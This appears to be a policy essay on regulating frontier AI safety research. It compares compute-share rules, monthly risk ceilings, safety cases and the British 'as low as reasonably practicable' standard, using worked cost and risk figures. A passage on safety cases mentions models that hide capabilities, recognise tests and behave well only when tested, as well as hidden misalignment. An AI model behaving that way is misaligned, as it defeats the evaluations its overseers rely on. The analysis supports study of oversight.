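Inspectors could enforce some parts of such a rule more easily than others. A cloud provider can see whether a computer is training a model or serving customers. It is harder to tell safety research from capability research, and good safety research can advance capability. A company that fell short of 25% could relabel some projects as safety research. Requiring the company to publish that research would let other scientists object to the labels, but some safety findings are dangerous to publish.

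In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour a rule that would apply only if slowing down became necessary. The government would then specify how much automation of AI research is likely to create severe risks. A company that passed this threshold would have an incentive to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. This avoids the cost of a permanent share, though the government would still have to choose the threshold. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks.

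### Taking computing power from customers or from research

If a company must do more safety research, it can get the extra computing power from two possible sources. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares them by how much customers would lose in each case.

Gan's model covers the 18 months AI would take, at full speed, to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost every mental task. Computing power doubles every six months. A regulator tries to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received in that period, or about 2.1 months' worth, and no advance in capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

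Taking the extra computing power from customers costs them services now, while taking it from capability research makes them wait longer for the finished system. How much the wait costs them depends on what happens to the 50% of computing power that capability research no longer needs once the system is finished:

| How much of the freed computing power goes to customers | Customers' share afterwards | Cheaper source of extra safety research |
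|---|---|---|
| All of it | 95% | Customers |
| 37% of it | 63.5% | Neither |
| None of it | 45% | Capability research |

In the central case, if customers will receive more than 63.5% of it, they lose less by giving up some services now than by accepting a delay, and below that share they lose less by waiting. The threshold depends on the model's other inputs. For example, it rises when the regulator lets customers lose more services.

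*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* also applies the model to an AI company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of computing costs were for something other than paying customers. In the model, once capability research's share passes 64%, taking computing power for safety research from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, even if customers later receive all the freed computing power. The 73% matches Anthropic's accounts and includes free access to Claude. Without free access, training, research and internal use make up at least 66% of computing costs. If safety research was 6% of that portion, capability research's share of the total was about 62%, which is below 64%. But because the 66% is a minimum, the accounts don't clearly show whether Anthropic's share is above or below 64%.

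In the main example, the regulator takes the extra computing power from customers and uses more of it early on, because knowledge gained early protects every later model and customers get more from computing power later, when the models are better. The probability of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. The 75% is an assumption Gan took from the AI Futures Project's worked example, not an estimate from data. When Gan assumes 25% instead, the probability falls to 14%. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers either final probability by less than one percentage point.

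These reductions are more alike than they look. Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance each month of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. If the hazards for all the months add up to H, the probability of a catastrophe is

**probability = 1 − e^(−H)**

The policy roughly halves H in both cases. H falls from 1.39 to 0.71 when the probability falls from 75% to 51%, and from 0.29 to 0.15 when the probability falls from 25% to 14%. If the policy also halved H for Jones's starting risk of 1%, the risk would fall to about 0.5%.

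Halving a 1% risk is worth about $150 billion under valuation C from the section on verdicts, which counts only $30 trillion of lost output. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, so 2.1 months of its services would cost customers about $12 billion at current prices. The total would be higher if several companies had to make the same sacrifice, as they might, and their services would be worth more during such rapid progress, but $12 billion is far below $150 billion. The weak point is again Δp, because the model's figure for the productivity of safety research comes from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured the real productivity.

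A regulator would have to choose the shares before finding out which ones are best. Using minimax regret, Gan finds that committing to fixed shares early does little harm, unless safety research also speeds up capability research.

### Setting a limit on the risk instead

A government could limit the danger a company creates and let the company set its own research budget. The AI Futures Project suggests a maximum of about 1% existential risk per company per month, with outside assessors estimating the risk. A company above the limit would have to slow down or find better protection. Companies would then do as much safety research as they needed to stay below the limit.

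These rules require different choices and different information:

| Rule | What someone has to choose | What someone has to measure | What can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy research while V × Δp > C | V | The effect of the next unit of research, and its opportunity cost | Risk and spending |
| Minimum share for safety | A percentage | Which work counts as safety research | Risk |
| Limit on risk | The tolerable risk | The risk itself | Delay and spending |

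Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government could promise both to keep such a limit and to delay no advance by more than a year. The year matters because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival country would need about that long to catch up if the leader stopped.

In this model, risk comes from two sources. A system already in use poses a risk every month that people use it, and training a stronger one adds a separate risk, however slowly the company does it. Slowing down therefore prolongs the first risk without removing the second. Extra time lowers the risk only if safety researchers use it well.

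Without protection, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the limit, which is close to 1% a month. Safety research would have to halve it about 5.8 times:

**months of research = log₂(unprotected hazard ÷ limit) × months per halving**

If the company used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months and the whole job about 17 months. At most 30 months are available, 18 at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay. The government can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as the model assumes. The same arithmetic shows what stricter limits would require:

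| Limit per month | Halvings needed | Months, using all computing power for safety | Lowest productivity that could be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1% | 5.8 | 17 | 0.57 times the assumed level |
| About 0.5% | 6.8 | 20 | 0.67 times |
| About 0.1% | 9.2 | 27 | 0.90 times |
| About 0.01% | 12.5 | 37 | 1.23 times |

Even these productivities would not be enough in practice, because the company also needs computing power to build the system. Gan proposes doing safety research first and developing the system later. Computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that starts development a year late can follow the original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. This plan works if safety research is at least about 0.69 times as productive as the model assumes, which is 21% above the minimum any plan would need.

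In its hardest feasible case, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The company would give up 13% of the value of its customer services over five years, including all of their value in the first two. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had committed to buying at least $265.6 billion of computing, and it is hard to see how a company with such bills could go two years without customers. The model does not cover whether the company would stay solvent.

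If the government knew that safety research was as productive as the model assumes, seven and a half months of learning first would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1% of the five-year value. Under a strict limit, better evidence about Δp could therefore be very valuable, since it would save customers about 9% of five years' services.

### Measuring a risk that has not happened

A government can't check whether a company is keeping to a limit of 1% risk of catastrophe a month by waiting to see if one happens. A company at that limit has an 89% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, and one with a tenth of the risk has a 99% chance. A safe year is therefore very little evidence of whether a company's risk is at the limit or a tenth of it.

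Industries that rarely have accidents often use a safety case instead. This is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. British operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to write them, and regulators look for weaknesses in the argument.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. It argues that the risk from misaligned models is low, based on eight main claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely", and that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent the catastrophic harm such misalignment could cause.

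A company can use an argument of this kind to choose which research to do next. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of hidden misalignment and safeguards would fail to stop the resulting harm 40% of the time. The risk is 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. To meet a limit of 0.5%, the company could lower the chance of misalignment to 1.25% or the failure rate of its safeguards to 25%, whichever is cheaper. It could make that choice without putting a price on a catastrophe.

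Trustworthy numbers are hard to find. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, thousands of good results may add little evidence that it is safe. Replacing numbers with words such as "very unlikely" doesn't help either, because one reader may take them to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 10,000.

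A limit also affects the amount of research only if missing it has consequences. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, accuses Anthropic of dropping from the latest version of its safety policy a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied by listing costly things the company had done for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts losses for safety, but they don't replace a rule about what happens when it can't show that the risk is acceptable.

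### As low as reasonably practicable

A simple limit treats risks just above and just below it very differently. A company above the limit may have to spend $10 billion on a tiny improvement, but once it is below, it has no duty to make a large improvement that costs $10 million.

British safety law deals with the second problem by requiring employers to make even tolerable risks as low as is reasonably practicable. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) concerned a coal miner killed when a mine roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

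The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides risks into three bands. For members of the public, it normally considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the employer must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

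In the terms used for safety research, a precaution is compulsory when

**V × Δp × D > C**

D, the disproportion factor, is greater than 1. British regulators have used values from about 2 to about 10. Suppose $1 billion of research would lower the risk of a catastrophe by 1 in 400,000. Under valuation B, which puts V at $340 trillion, the reduction is worth $850 million, so the research fails the ordinary test. With a D of 3, the reduction counts as $2.55 billion, and the company has to pay for the research. Under valuation C, the reduction counts as only $750 million even with a D of 10, so the company may refuse.

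This standard therefore needs a figure for V, as the ordinary test does. It favours caution in close cases, which is reasonable when the company keeps the profit and other people bear the risk. But a factor of 10 is small when valuations A and C differ by a factor of more than 100.

The British limit would also be far stricter than the one proposed for AI. A risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% a year. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk would be more than a thousand times what the Health and Safety Executive would normally accept. Based on the last table, meeting the British limit would take nearly four years of only safety research.

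### The valuation inside a limit

The AI Futures Project's example limit is so much looser partly because the project is comparing it with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and 1% a month is a big improvement on that. A stricter limit could also let a rival overtake the leading companies. Anyone who accepts 1% a month for these reasons has weighed the danger against the drawbacks of delay, which requires some view of V and C.

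The cost of tightening a limit shows roughly what that view is. Suppose making the limit slightly stricter would lower the total risk by 0.1 percentage points and cost the public $50 billion in lost or delayed services. A government that tightens the limit is treating V as at least $50 trillion ($50 billion divided by 0.1%), and one that refuses because of the cost is treating V as less. Someone who holds valuation A or B would tighten the limit, while someone who holds C would not.

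The total risk also depends on the number of companies. If five companies each ran a 1% risk of catastrophe a month, the chance of one within a year would be about 45%. A limit of 1% a month for the whole industry would allow the five an average of only 0.2% each. Dividing that allowance would mean deciding whose products are worth the risk, and a sixth company could enter only if the others became safer or the government accepted more risk.

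People with very different valuations can still agree on some limits. In Gan's example, the plan that stays within the limit gives up 13% of five years of services and lowers the risk by about 67 percentage points. Under valuation C, that reduction is worth $20 trillion. The plan is worthwhile unless five years of the company's services are worth more than about $155 trillion, roughly what the whole American economy produces in that time. Someone who holds valuation A would accept the plan even more readily than someone who holds C, if both believed the 75% figure. They might still disagree about a limit of 0.1% a month, where the further reduction in risk is smaller and customers would probably lose more.
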